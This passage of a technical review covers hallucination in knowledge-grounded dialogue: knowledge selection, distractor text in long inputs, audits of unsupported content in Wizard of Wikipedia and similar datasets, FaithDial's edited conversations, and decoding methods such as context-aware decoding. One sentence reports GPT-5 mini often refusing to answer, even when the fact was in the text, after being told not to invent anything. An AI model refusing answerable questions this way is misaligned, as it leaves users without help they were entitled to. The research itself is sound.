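| 256 | 20.3% | 9.3 | 25.6 |
| 512 | 8.5% | 9.7 | 21.8 |
| 1,024 | 4.1% | 10.7 | 19.7 |

With a full window, GPT-2 had the right sentence every time and still scored below KnowledGPT, which usually had a different one.

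### When several sentences would serve

KnowledGPT's selector matched the wizard's choice 28.0% of the time on seen topics and 25.4% on unseen ones. Both rates are higher than the 17.1% that people achieved in Kim and colleagues' small test and the 2.7% from random choice. Kim and colleagues argue that, except after a direct question, a speaker can continue a conversation with many different facts. A choice that differs from the wizard's may therefore still be a good one.

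Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, measured how often more than one knowledge sentence suits the next reply. They took one turn from each of 798 Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues, with about 30 candidate sentences per turn, and ten crowdworkers marked every sentence that could go into the next reply. If a sentence counted as relevant when at least 60% of the workers marked it, the average turn had eight relevant sentences, and only 5% of turns had exactly one. In one dialogue, a user asks about famous guitarists, and the gold sentence is about Eric Clapton, but sentences about Buddy Guy and John Mayall would work just as well.

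The gold sentence is sometimes a bad choice. It missed the cutoff in 160 of the 697 turns where it was among the candidates. When one user mentions a past heartbreak, for example, the gold sentence is a plot summary about a couple on the day before Valentine's Day.

Eric and colleagues also gave a fine-tuned GPT-2 either the gold sentence or the one that most crowdworkers had marked. Two raters scored the replies in 100 conversations on a scale of 0 to 2. Using the crowd's sentence instead of the gold one raised informativeness from 1.18 to 1.29 on seen topics and from 1.00 to 1.25 on unseen ones. A selector that reproduced the gold labels perfectly would therefore not produce the most informative replies.

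Some of the mismatches are still real errors. Eric and colleagues tested several selectors against the crowd's judgments. A simple word-overlap method put a relevant sentence first in 74% of turns on seen topics and 66% on unseen ones. A neural model trained on the new labels did so in 84% and 75%. If KnowledGPT's selector is comparable, most of its mismatches are acceptable, but perhaps a quarter of its choices are sentences that most people would not use. These errors matter most after a direct question. If a user asks where the name Gouda comes from and the selector picks a sentence about cow's milk, GPT-2 has to answer from stored knowledge or avoid the question.

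### Selecting by generating a sentence number

KnowledGPT encodes each candidate sentence separately, which makes some of them hard to interpret. *Generative Knowledge Selection for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogues* (Sun, Ren and Ren, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "This work led to their". Without the sentences before it, the selector can't tell that "their" refers to the actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil.

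GenKS numbers the candidate knowledge sentences and gives them to BART in their original order, along with the dialogue. BART then generates the number of the sentence it will use, followed by the reply. GenKS also labels earlier turns with the number and article title of the sentence they drew on, so the model can track how the conversation has moved between articles.

BART's window also holds 1,024 tokens, so GenKS still has to shorten its input. It cuts the history to 256 tokens, and a small ranking model keeps only one passage. The ranking model picks the right passage about 76% of the time, which limits the accuracy of every later step.

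| Selector | Seen topics | Unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| KnowledGPT | 28.0% | 25.4% |
| BART, judging each sentence separately | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| GenKS, sentences shuffled | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| GenKS | 34.2% | 36.6% |

The comparison with KnowledGPT is uneven because BART has 400 million parameters. The two middle rows are more informative and suggest that reading the sentences together helps, and that keeping them in order helps further, especially on unseen topics.

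The replies improved less than the selection did. GenKS had an F1 of 22.9 on seen topics, against 22.0 when it received the sentences chosen by the separate BART classifier. Sun and colleagues also had three people use Google to check 100 replies from each test set. On a scale from 0 to 1, GenKS scored 0.89 for factuality on seen topics and 0.91 on unseen topics, compared with 0.87 and 0.83 for KnowledGPT. When Sun and colleagues supplied the gold sentence, F1 rose to 38.8, but this overstates what better selection could achieve, since F1 measures agreement with one particular human reply.

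### Irrelevant text in larger windows

Current chat models can take all 61 sentences at once. *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?* (2024) uses a prompt for Wizard of Wikipedia that lists the retrieved sentences and allows the model to use any or none of them. Whether this is safe depends on how well the model ignores irrelevant sentences. Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because each higher limit made the input both longer and less relevant, but later work separates the effects of length and relevance.

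Long inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when it can retrieve the facts it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put unrelated essays between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the model could not attend to the filler at all. Closed models generally lost less accuracy. With blank space as filler, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, although Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 on one task. GPT-4o improved by up to 4% on a long-context test when it was asked to select the relevant knowledge itself, by reciting the facts it needed and then answering from a short prompt containing only those.

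The kind of text matters too. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept inputs at a fixed length and varied the share of passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B suffered 58% of its total loss in accuracy on one test when this share rose from zero to just 10%. Their explanation comes from the softmax in attention. If p is the share of on-topic distractors, the attention on the right passage is approximately

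1 / ( 1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c )

where a and b are the weights the distractors would have if all were off topic or all on topic, and c is the weight of the question and instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, b was about 340 times a when the off-topic text was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky. At p = 0.1, the on-topic passages already make up about 97% of the distractors' weight, so adding more changes little. Removing some of them also helps little, except by shortening the input. Gao and colleagues found a separate benefit only when almost none were left.

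Off-topic sentences can also reduce accuracy. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied five models, including GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. In their running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's raw score for "Berlin", even though the added sentence doesn't suggest another answer. They traced part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, which shift some attention from the question to the irrelevant words and then contribute less to the correct answer. In four larger models, blocking about ten such heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy.

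The harm varies greatly between models. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in Balzac's novels and filled each model's window with the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a window of a million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2, with one of 128,000, each answered 99% of the simple lookup questions correctly. GPT-5 mini answered 89% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 68%. Telling GPT-5 mini not to make anything up lowered its score to 72%, because it often refused to answer even when the fact was in the text.

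None of these experiments used grounded dialogue, and most used inputs many times longer than 1,600 tokens. A strong current model would probably have no trouble finding a stated fact among 61 sentences. But the candidates in Wizard of Wikipedia come from a search on the conversation's words, so many are on topic, and on-topic text hurt performance most in Gao and colleagues' tests. Choosing among them also takes more judgment than looking up a fact.

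Training a model to answer from supplied documents can make it rely on them too heavily. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes this happening when the synthetic long-context training data consisted only of questions answered by supplied documents, as it did at first. The developers measured the problem by comparing the model's accuracy on factual questions with and without added documents that did not contain the answer.

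## Checking the training conversations for invented content

GPT-2 invents facts even when its input contains the gold sentence, so poor selection can't be the only cause. The training data may be another cause, because the model learns to imitate the human replies in it. Dziri, Milton and colleagues checked how often the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat contain information that their snippets don't support.

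### Labelling the replies

Each reply received one of five labels, depending on whether its content follows from the snippet alone. This table illustrates the labels with replies to a user who asks where the name Gouda comes from, using the snippet from the worked example.

| Label | Meaning | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The snippet supports everything in the reply | It comes from the Dutch city of Gouda. |
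| Hallucination | The snippet does not support the content | My grandmother always had some in the fridge. |
| Partial hallucination | Some content is supported and some is not | It comes from the city of Gouda, which I visited last year. |
| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts | Good question! |
| Uncooperative | The snippet supports the reply, but the reply does not suit the conversation | Gouda is a mild, creamy cheese made from cow's milk. |

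Generic replies have their own label because they do little harm. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) argues that a system that admits it doesn't know something is better than one that misleads the user.

A second set of labels, from a scheme by William Stiles, describes what the speaker is doing. The six speech acts are disclosure (opinions, feelings and personal experience), edification (objective information), advisement, confirmation, question and acknowledgement. One reply can contain several.

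Two students with a background in linguistics labelled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset. Dziri, Milton and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For the five support labels, kappa was 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on Topical-Chat. For the speech acts, it was 0.78, 0.78 and 0.72, in the same order.

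Four crowdworkers then labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, which has the shortest snippets and so is the quickest to check. In a separate test, three workers labelled each of 500 replies, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for support and 0.61 for speech acts.

### What the human writers added

These are the linguists' results for the human replies, in percent. The figures for generic replies come from a later paper by the same group.

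| Dataset | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total unsupported | Entailed | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| Topical-Chat | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |

The totals are similar, but writers in Wizard of Wikipedia usually used the snippet and added something of their own, while most replies in CMU-DoG contain nothing from the film document. The collection rules probably explain much of this difference. The audit left out Wizard of Wikipedia turns where the wizard chose no sentence, but it couldn't do the same for CMU-DoG, which doesn't record those choices.

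The crowdworkers found more unsupported content in Wizard of Wikipedia than the linguists did, 74.4% compared with 62.0%. The linguists' figure comes from 200 replies and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The crowdworkers seem to have applied the labels more strictly.

Most of the unsupported content is personal disclosure, which accounted for 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. In one Wizard of Wikipedia example, the snippet is about time-travel stories that change history, and the wizard replies that their favourite version of time travel is in a Harry Potter story. The writers also added facts that the snippet lacks, some true and some false.

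### Should opinions count as hallucinations?

In the audit, an opinion or feeling counts as a hallucination if the snippet doesn't support it. This rule suits a system meant only to pass on information from a source. Rashkin and colleagues define their task this way and rule out invented personal traits such as "I love dogs, too!"

The training conversations also contain claims that a machine can't truthfully make. In an example from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), a user says they were born in Kentucky, and the wizard answers that their own parents are from there. That may well be true of the crowdworker, but it is false when a language model writes it. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully say various lines from dialogue datasets. The crowdworkers judged about 14% of roughly 100 sampled wizard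 turns impossible for a machine. They also rejected about half of the persona sentences from PersonaChat, the dataset behind TransferTransfo.

But 14% is much lower than the share of wizard replies with unsupported disclosure, which is about 30% if the audit's figures include both full and partial hallucinations. The samples differ, but the raters probably accepted many opinions from a machine. Calling a film wonderful is less misleading than inventing a childhood in Kentucky, and both differ from a factual error such as giving the wrong year for the film.

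*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a fact-checking dataset based on Wizard of Wikipedia, instead puts replies that contain only opinions or personal information in a separate "non-verifiable" class. This distinction is hard to apply, and agreement on it was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. One difficult case was the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time, which could be an opinion or a statement about the band's standing.

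CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) used a compromise in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. In one example, the snippet defines a turkey in bowling as three consecutive strikes. If a reply gives this definition and adds that getting a turkey is hard, annotators ignore the opinion. If the reply contains only the opinion, they mark all of it as a hallucination. This rule would lower the hallucination rate most in Wizard of Wikipedia, where 42.3% of replies mix supported and unsupported content, and would barely change it in CMU-DoG, where only 5.1% do.

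The same question arises for facts that are true but missing from the source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithBench, a collection of labelled summaries. Its annotators called an addition "benign" if world knowledge supported it and "unwanted" if it was unsupported or contradicted the article.

The audit's totals therefore measure how often a model trained on these datasets has to predict content that it can't get from the snippet, not how often the replies are factually wrong. If we allow every hallucination that involves disclosure, about 30% of the replies in Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG and 25% in Topical-Chat are still unsupported, but these include irrelevant questions and advice as well as facts.

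### Do models hallucinate more than their training data?

Dziri, Milton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and DoHA, the BART model with separate attention to the document, on each dataset. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model on each test set. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Writer | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Total unsupported | Entailed | Uncooperative |
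|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Human | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CMU-DoG | Human | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Topical-Chat | Human | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
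| | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated more in total than the human writers on every dataset, which Dziri, Milton and colleagues call amplification. A version of GPT-2 with control codes had a lower total on Wizard of Wikipedia, but many of its replies were uncooperative. GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated mainly through disclosure, and did so more than the human writers. For example, when asked about cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it had been "doing the art of photography for over 15 years now".

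The paper's table shows that GPT-2 increased total hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia by 19.2 points, from 62.0% to 81.2%. The text describes this as the increase in full hallucination, but full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial hallucination fell. The rise in full hallucination is more revealing than the rise in the total because it reflects how much less GPT-2 used the snippet. About 75% of the human replies contained something from it, compared with about 30% of GPT-2's.

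However, the linguists labelled human replies from the training sets and model replies from the test sets. Wizard of Wikipedia's test data includes the unseen topics, which may be harder for a model. A cleaner comparison would use human and model replies to the same test turns.

Sampling error matters too. For a rate p measured on n replies, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

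The human rate of 62.0% has a margin of error of 6.7 points with n = 200. The margin for the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of the squares of their two margins.

| Increase over the human total, in points | GPT-2 | DoHA |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 19.2 ± 8.6 | 6.5 ± 9.3 |
| CMU-DoG | 15.0 ± 8.5 | 6.0 ± 9.0 |
| Topical-Chat | 15.1 ± 8.7 | 14.1 ± 8.8 |

GPT-2's increases are too large to be sampling error. DoHA's are clear only on Topical-Chat.

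*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) reports another human evaluation, with different results. It used Wizard of Wikipedia test turns that follow a question, with 200 examples for each source of replies and five annotators per example. Annotators judged only 15.6% of the human replies to be fully supported. All four trained models scored higher, though the original Wizard of Wikipedia model's 19.8% is within sampling error of the human rate. T5, a pre-trained encoder-decoder from Google, reached 39.8%, a multitask dialogue model 60.1%, and a version of T5 trained to be faithful 92.4%.

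These models did not include GPT-2, so the result doesn't contradict the audit's figures for it. But the result shows that a model can be more faithful than the conversations it learned from. Amplification therefore depends on the model, and perhaps on the kind of turn, since a question invites both people and models to use the snippet.

### FaithDial: editing the conversations

If the model learns to hallucinate from its training data, one remedy is to correct the data. For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired crowdworkers to edit conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Editing was quicker than writing new conversations and preserved most of the original exchange. It also produced pairs of faithful and unfaithful replies to the same turn, which are useful for training.

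Workers first labelled each wizard reply with the audit's categories and then followed these rules:

- If the reply contains unsupported content, replace that content with information from the snippet. Paraphrase the snippet instead of copying from it.
- If the snippet doesn't answer the user, admit this and continue the conversation with something the snippet does contain.
- If the reply is generic, add information from the snippet.
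- If the reply is faithful but uncooperative, make it fit the conversation.
- If an edit makes the user's next turn incoherent, edit that turn as well.

The editing also turns the wizard into a bot. In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally replies that it loves to surf. In the edited version, it says that surfing is impossible for a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks and paraphrases the snippet's description of a surfer riding a wave towards the shore.

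FaithDial has 50,761 utterances in 5,649 dialogues. It includes all the eligible conversations from the validation and test sets, but only 44% of those from the training set because the budget didn't allow more. Workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the user's turns.

Three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and, by majority vote, rated 94.4% faithful. Before editing, 20.9% of wizard replies were both faithful and cooperative, 71.4% contained hallucinations, and the rest were generic or uncooperative.

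The 94.4% depends on a looser standard than FaithDial's formal definition, which requires the snippet to entail the reply. A snippet about surfing doesn't entail that the speaker is a bot or is sorry to hear about the sharks. The annotators must have accepted statements like these, because admissions of ignorance are common in FaithDial. In a sample of 45 dialogues, 48% contained questions or remarks that couldn't be answered from the snippet, and in those dialogues an average of 33% of the wizard's replies were fallbacks. The exception is sensible because the statements are true of a bot, but it means that models trained on FaithDial learn to be honest about themselves as well as faithful to the snippet.

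Replies can be faithful to the snippet and still be engaging. Of the supported replies in FaithDial, 35.5% gave information along with a follow-up question, and 36.2% gave it with an opinion that the snippet supports. Supported replies in the original dataset consisted almost entirely of plain information. FaithDial's writers also copied shorter stretches of the snippet, although they used about the same share of its words.

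### Training on the edited conversations

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues trained several models on each version of the data and tested them all on FaithDial's test set. In the table, "both" means training on Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial. The classifier estimates whether a reply is unfaithful. Q² checks whether questions about the reply have the same answers in the snippet, and a higher score is better.

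| Model | Training data | Replies flagged by the classifier | Q² (0 to 100) | Word overlap with the snippet (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 60.1% | 51.4 | 47.7 |
| | FaithDial | 5.8% | 69.8 | 50.4 |
| | Both | 7.2% | 73.4 | 54.2 |
| DoHA | Wizard of Wikipedia | 53.2% | 70.1 | 56.1 |
| | FaithDial | 4.9% | 78.3 | 58.3 |
| | Both | 1.6% | 77.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-2 improved on all three measures, even though it was trained on fewer conversations. Its word overlap with the snippet rose only slightly, so copying more does not fully explain why it became more faithful.

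The fall from 60.1% to 5.8% probably overstates GPT-2's improvement. The classifier was trained on the same project's data, with hallucinated Wizard of Wikipedia replies as its unfaithful examples and mostly edited replies as its faithful ones. It may therefore be more likely to label a reply faithful if it resembles the edited replies in style, and a model trained on FaithDial imitates that style. Human ratings of T5 support this explanation. The classifier's rate for T5 fell from 46.5% to 4.3%, but human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies before and 23.2% after. There are no human ratings for GPT-2, but its true rate after training on FaithDial is likely to be well above 5.8%.

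The human ratings for T5 also cover three other test sets. Three people rated each of 200 replies per model. They also scored faithful replies from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness, putting the snippet into new words, and engagingness.

| Test set | Training data | Hallucinated | Cooperative | New words | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
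| | FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 2.96 | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| | FaithDial | 24.2% | 3.54 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 2.51 | 1.57 |
| | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 3.23 | 2.14 |
| Topical-Chat | Topical-Chat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 3.44 | 2.20 |

Training T5 on FaithDial reduced its hallucinations on all four test sets, including two whose conversations it had not trained on. The model still hallucinated in nearly half its replies on CMU-DoG and 41% on Topical-Chat, where the snippets are much longer. Its faithful replies were also less cooperative there than those of the model trained on the dataset itself. The paper reports that engagingness fell on both datasets, but its table shows a drop only on Topical-Chat.

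These ratings also help separate the effects of the data from those of the model. T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia hallucinated less often than the human writers in the audit. On CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat, its rates were slightly higher than theirs, but within sampling error. T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies, although only 5.6% of its training replies contained hallucinations. Different raters judged the two sets of replies, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. Training on FaithDial's edited replies removed more than half of T5's hallucinations, but copying the faults in those replies can't explain most of the hallucinations that remained.

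FaithDial also seems to help when the snippet has no answer. On 200 unanswerable questions, raters approved of 83.2% of the replies from a T5 model trained on FaithDial, compared with 33.3% for one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. But the two models also used different training methods, so the data may not account for the whole difference. The FaithDial model had an extra loss for telling faithful replies from hallucinated ones, while the Wizard of Wikipedia model skipped training examples on which its loss was high.

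### How later researchers have used FaithDial

FaithDial's labels have been useful even without its edited replies. In *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023), Daheim, Dziri and colleagues used them to pick out hallucinated replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. They trained a model on these replies, then took the weights of an ordinary dialogue model and partly removed from them what the first model had learned. They warn that discouraging hallucination alone can make a model copy more from its source, which FaithDial's ban on copying was meant to prevent.

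FaithDial is also used to test newer models. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare decoding methods on Llama 2, and calls it a benchmark for "hallucination-free dialogues". This is slightly overstated, since 5.6% of the checked replies were hallucinated.

Scores on FaithDial aren't always comparable, because later papers sometimes change the definition of hallucination. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a Claude model as the judge. The prompt allows facts from the dialogue history as well as the snippet, and conversational filler with no factual content, but it counts broken or repetitive text as hallucination. So a reply that repeats an unsupported claim the user has just made counts as faithful, although it would be a hallucination under the original FaithDial definition.

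## Choosing a decoding method

Better training conversations change the probabilities that GPT-2 assigns to each possible next token. The decoding method turns those probabilities into a reply, and a developer can change it without retraining the model.

Suppose a user asks who wrote the novel *Crescendo*, and the input contains the fact "Crescendo, written by, Becca Fitzpatrick". The model has generated "The author is" and must generate a name next. The probabilities below are invented, and each full name counts as one token for simplicity.

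| Next token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Becca Fitzpatrick (supported) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Stephenie Meyer | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| John Green | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Suzanne Collins | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Veronica Roth | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Cassandra Clare | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 60 other authors, 0.001 each | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Greedy search always takes the most probable token, so here it never produces a wrong name. If Meyer were the most probable instead, it would produce the wrong name every time.

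Beam search keeps several unfinished replies at once and ranks them by the product of their token probabilities. With two beams, it keeps Fitzpatrick and Meyer after this step. Fitzpatrick will usually rank first, but a later token can reverse the order. If the best continuation after "Becca Fitzpatrick" has a probability of 0.20, and the reply ends after "Stephenie Meyer" with a probability of 0.95, the products are 0.110 and 0.114, so beam search ranks the wrong name first.

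Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws one at random. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales and draws in the same way.

| Method | Names kept | Chance of a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1 | 0% |
| Beam search | 2 | 0%, unless later tokens reverse the order |
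| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 5 | 0.36 / 0.91 = 39.6% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 20 | 0.404 / 0.954 = 42.3% |
| Sampling from all names | 66 | 45% |

The nucleus is smaller when the probability is concentrated on fewer names. If Fitzpatrick had a probability of 0.95, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would keep only that name, while top-20 would also keep 19 wrong ones. The risk of error grows with the number of names in a reply. With three names to fill in and the earlier probabilities, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would get at least one wrong 78% of the time, assuming independent draws.

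Developers accept this risk because sampling gives more varied replies. Greedy search always gives the same reply to the same input, and it tends towards stock phrases.

### Five settings tested on GPT-2

Dziri and colleagues measured the effect of decoding before they built Neural Path Hunter, their method for repairing finished replies. They fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and collected 300 replies with each of five decoding settings. Three trained annotators labelled every reply, and the majority label was used. Their agreement was 0.72 (Krippendorff's alpha). The results are given as percentages.

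| Setting | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Total hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 | 69.0 | 9.7 |
| Beam search | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 | 68.0 | 6.3 |
| Nucleus 0.9 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 31.7 | 64.7 | 3.7 |
| Nucleus 0.5 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 33.0 | 59.9 | 7.0 |
| Top-20 | 28.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 55.0 | 4.7 |

These rates are far below the 81.2% that linguists found for GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The two studies used different datasets and instructions, so the rates are useful here only for comparing settings.

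Dziri and colleagues conclude that greedy search produces the least hallucination because the model often assigns the highest probability to the correct reply. They also conclude that more diverse replies go with more hallucination, and they treat a low share of generic replies as a sign of diversity.

Their paper reports 90% intervals, but some are too narrow to account for the sampling of replies. The interval for the share of top-20 replies that are faithful is ±0.6 points, whereas a sample of 300 replies would give about ±4.7. The 95% margins below come from the standard formula for two independent samples.

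| Comparison | Difference in total hallucination, in points |
|---|---|
| Top-20 minus greedy | 19.0 ± 7.2 |
| Nucleus 0.5 minus greedy | 11.7 ± 7.1 |
| Nucleus 0.9 minus greedy | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Beam search minus greedy | 4.3 ± 6.8 |
| Nucleus 0.9 minus nucleus 0.5 | −1.3 ± 7.5 |

The gap between greedy search and top-20 is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that more diverse decoding goes with more hallucination is weaker. Nucleus 0.9 keeps more tokens than nucleus 0.5 and gave fewer generic replies, so it should have hallucinated more, but its rate was slightly lower, by an amount well within sampling error. Across the five settings, the correlation between the generic share and the hallucination rate is −0.72. With only five points, it would need to be stronger than about −0.88 to be statistically significant.

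The data do support the narrower claim that sampling hallucinated more often than search. Combined, the three sampling settings hallucinated in 35.0% of replies and the two search methods in 23.5%, a difference of 11.5 ± 4.6 points. Nucleus 0.5's poor result is still odd, because it is identical to greedy search whenever one token has at least half the probability. GPT-2 must often have given its top token a lower probability than in the *Crescendo* example.

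Greedy search gave more generic replies than nucleus 0.9, by 6.0 ± 4.0 points, and annotators judged 95.7% of its replies grammatical, compared with 99.1% for nucleus 0.9. So part of its advantage over nucleus 0.9 came from its replies containing less information. Its gain over top-20 was more useful, since its share of faithful replies was 14 points higher and its share of generic ones only 5 points higher.

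### Favouring words that the snippet makes more likely

Even greedy search fails when a famous wrong name has the highest probability. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, tries to correct this by running the model twice for each token, once with the supplied text and once without it. The new distribution is

softmax[ (1 + α) logit(y | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − α logit(y | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

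Here c is the supplied text, x is the question or conversation, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the reply's earlier tokens, and a logit is the model's raw score for a token. α controls the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. At α = 1, each token's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the text, divided by its probability without the text.

Suppose Meyer leads even though the input names Fitzpatrick:

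| Name | With the fact | Without the fact | Squared, then divided | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becca Fitzpatrick | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.600 | 0.80 |
| Stephenie Meyer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.17 |
| John Green | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.03 |

The name Fitzpatrick ranks first because the fact made it four times as likely. A developer still has to choose between greedy search and sampling to pick a token from the new distribution.

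Shi and colleagues tested CAD on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages have the true answer replaced by another name, which the model should give as its answer. CAD raised the accuracy of the smaller GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-2, from 19.1% to 41.2%. With the original passages, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.9%. CAD also raised the factual consistency of LLaMA-30B's news summaries, as measured by FactKB, from 76.8 to 87.8.

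Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, applied the same idea to dialogue. Their rule picks the token v with the highest value of

(1 − α) log P(v | d, h, r) + α log[ P(v | d, h, r) / P(v | h, r) ]

where d is the document, h is the dialogue history, r is the reply so far and α is between 0 and 1. The second term sometimes favoured document words that broke the grammar, so they allowed only tokens from the nucleus. On Topical-Chat with beam search, the method raised Q², the question-based faithfulness score, from 0.68 to 0.73, while BLEU fell from 6.63 to 5.65. The lower BLEU is not necessarily a loss, because the human replies it compares against contain so much unsupported content.

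Another dialogue method subtracts a prediction made without the earlier conversation, instead of one made without the knowledge. *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases this second prediction on the knowledge and the user's latest message. Subtracting it from the normal prediction makes words less likely if the knowledge suggests them but the conversation doesn't call for them. The subtraction fades quickly, so it mainly affects the start of the reply.

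They tested it on Chinese conversations about films, music and travel, using GLM, a model with 10 billion parameters. The share of replies with false information fell from 39.0% to 17.3%, while the share of generic replies barely increased, from 20.2% to 21.0%. The improvement was much smaller when people chatted with the system live. The hallucination score fell from 0.226 to 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1, and informativeness went from 1.74 to 1.72 out of 2.

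### Context-Fidelity Boosting

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, add to the scores of words in the source instead of subtracting a second prediction:

new logit(w) = logit(w) + Δ(w) if w appears in the source, and logit(w) otherwise

In the simplest version, Δ is a constant. A boost of 1 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7, which would raise Fitzpatrick's probability from 0.40 to 0.64 in the example above if the other names are not in the source. A "context-aware" version makes the boost larger when the source changes the model's next-token distribution more. A "token-aware" version also gives more of the boost to source words that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

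These are the results for Llama-3-8B. AdaCAD is a variant of CAD that sets α for each token according to how much the two distributions differ.

| Method | News summaries (XSum), FactKB | Questions, passage agrees with stored knowledge | Questions, passage contradicts it (NQ-Swap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 45.8 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 42.8 | 48.4% | 86.5% |
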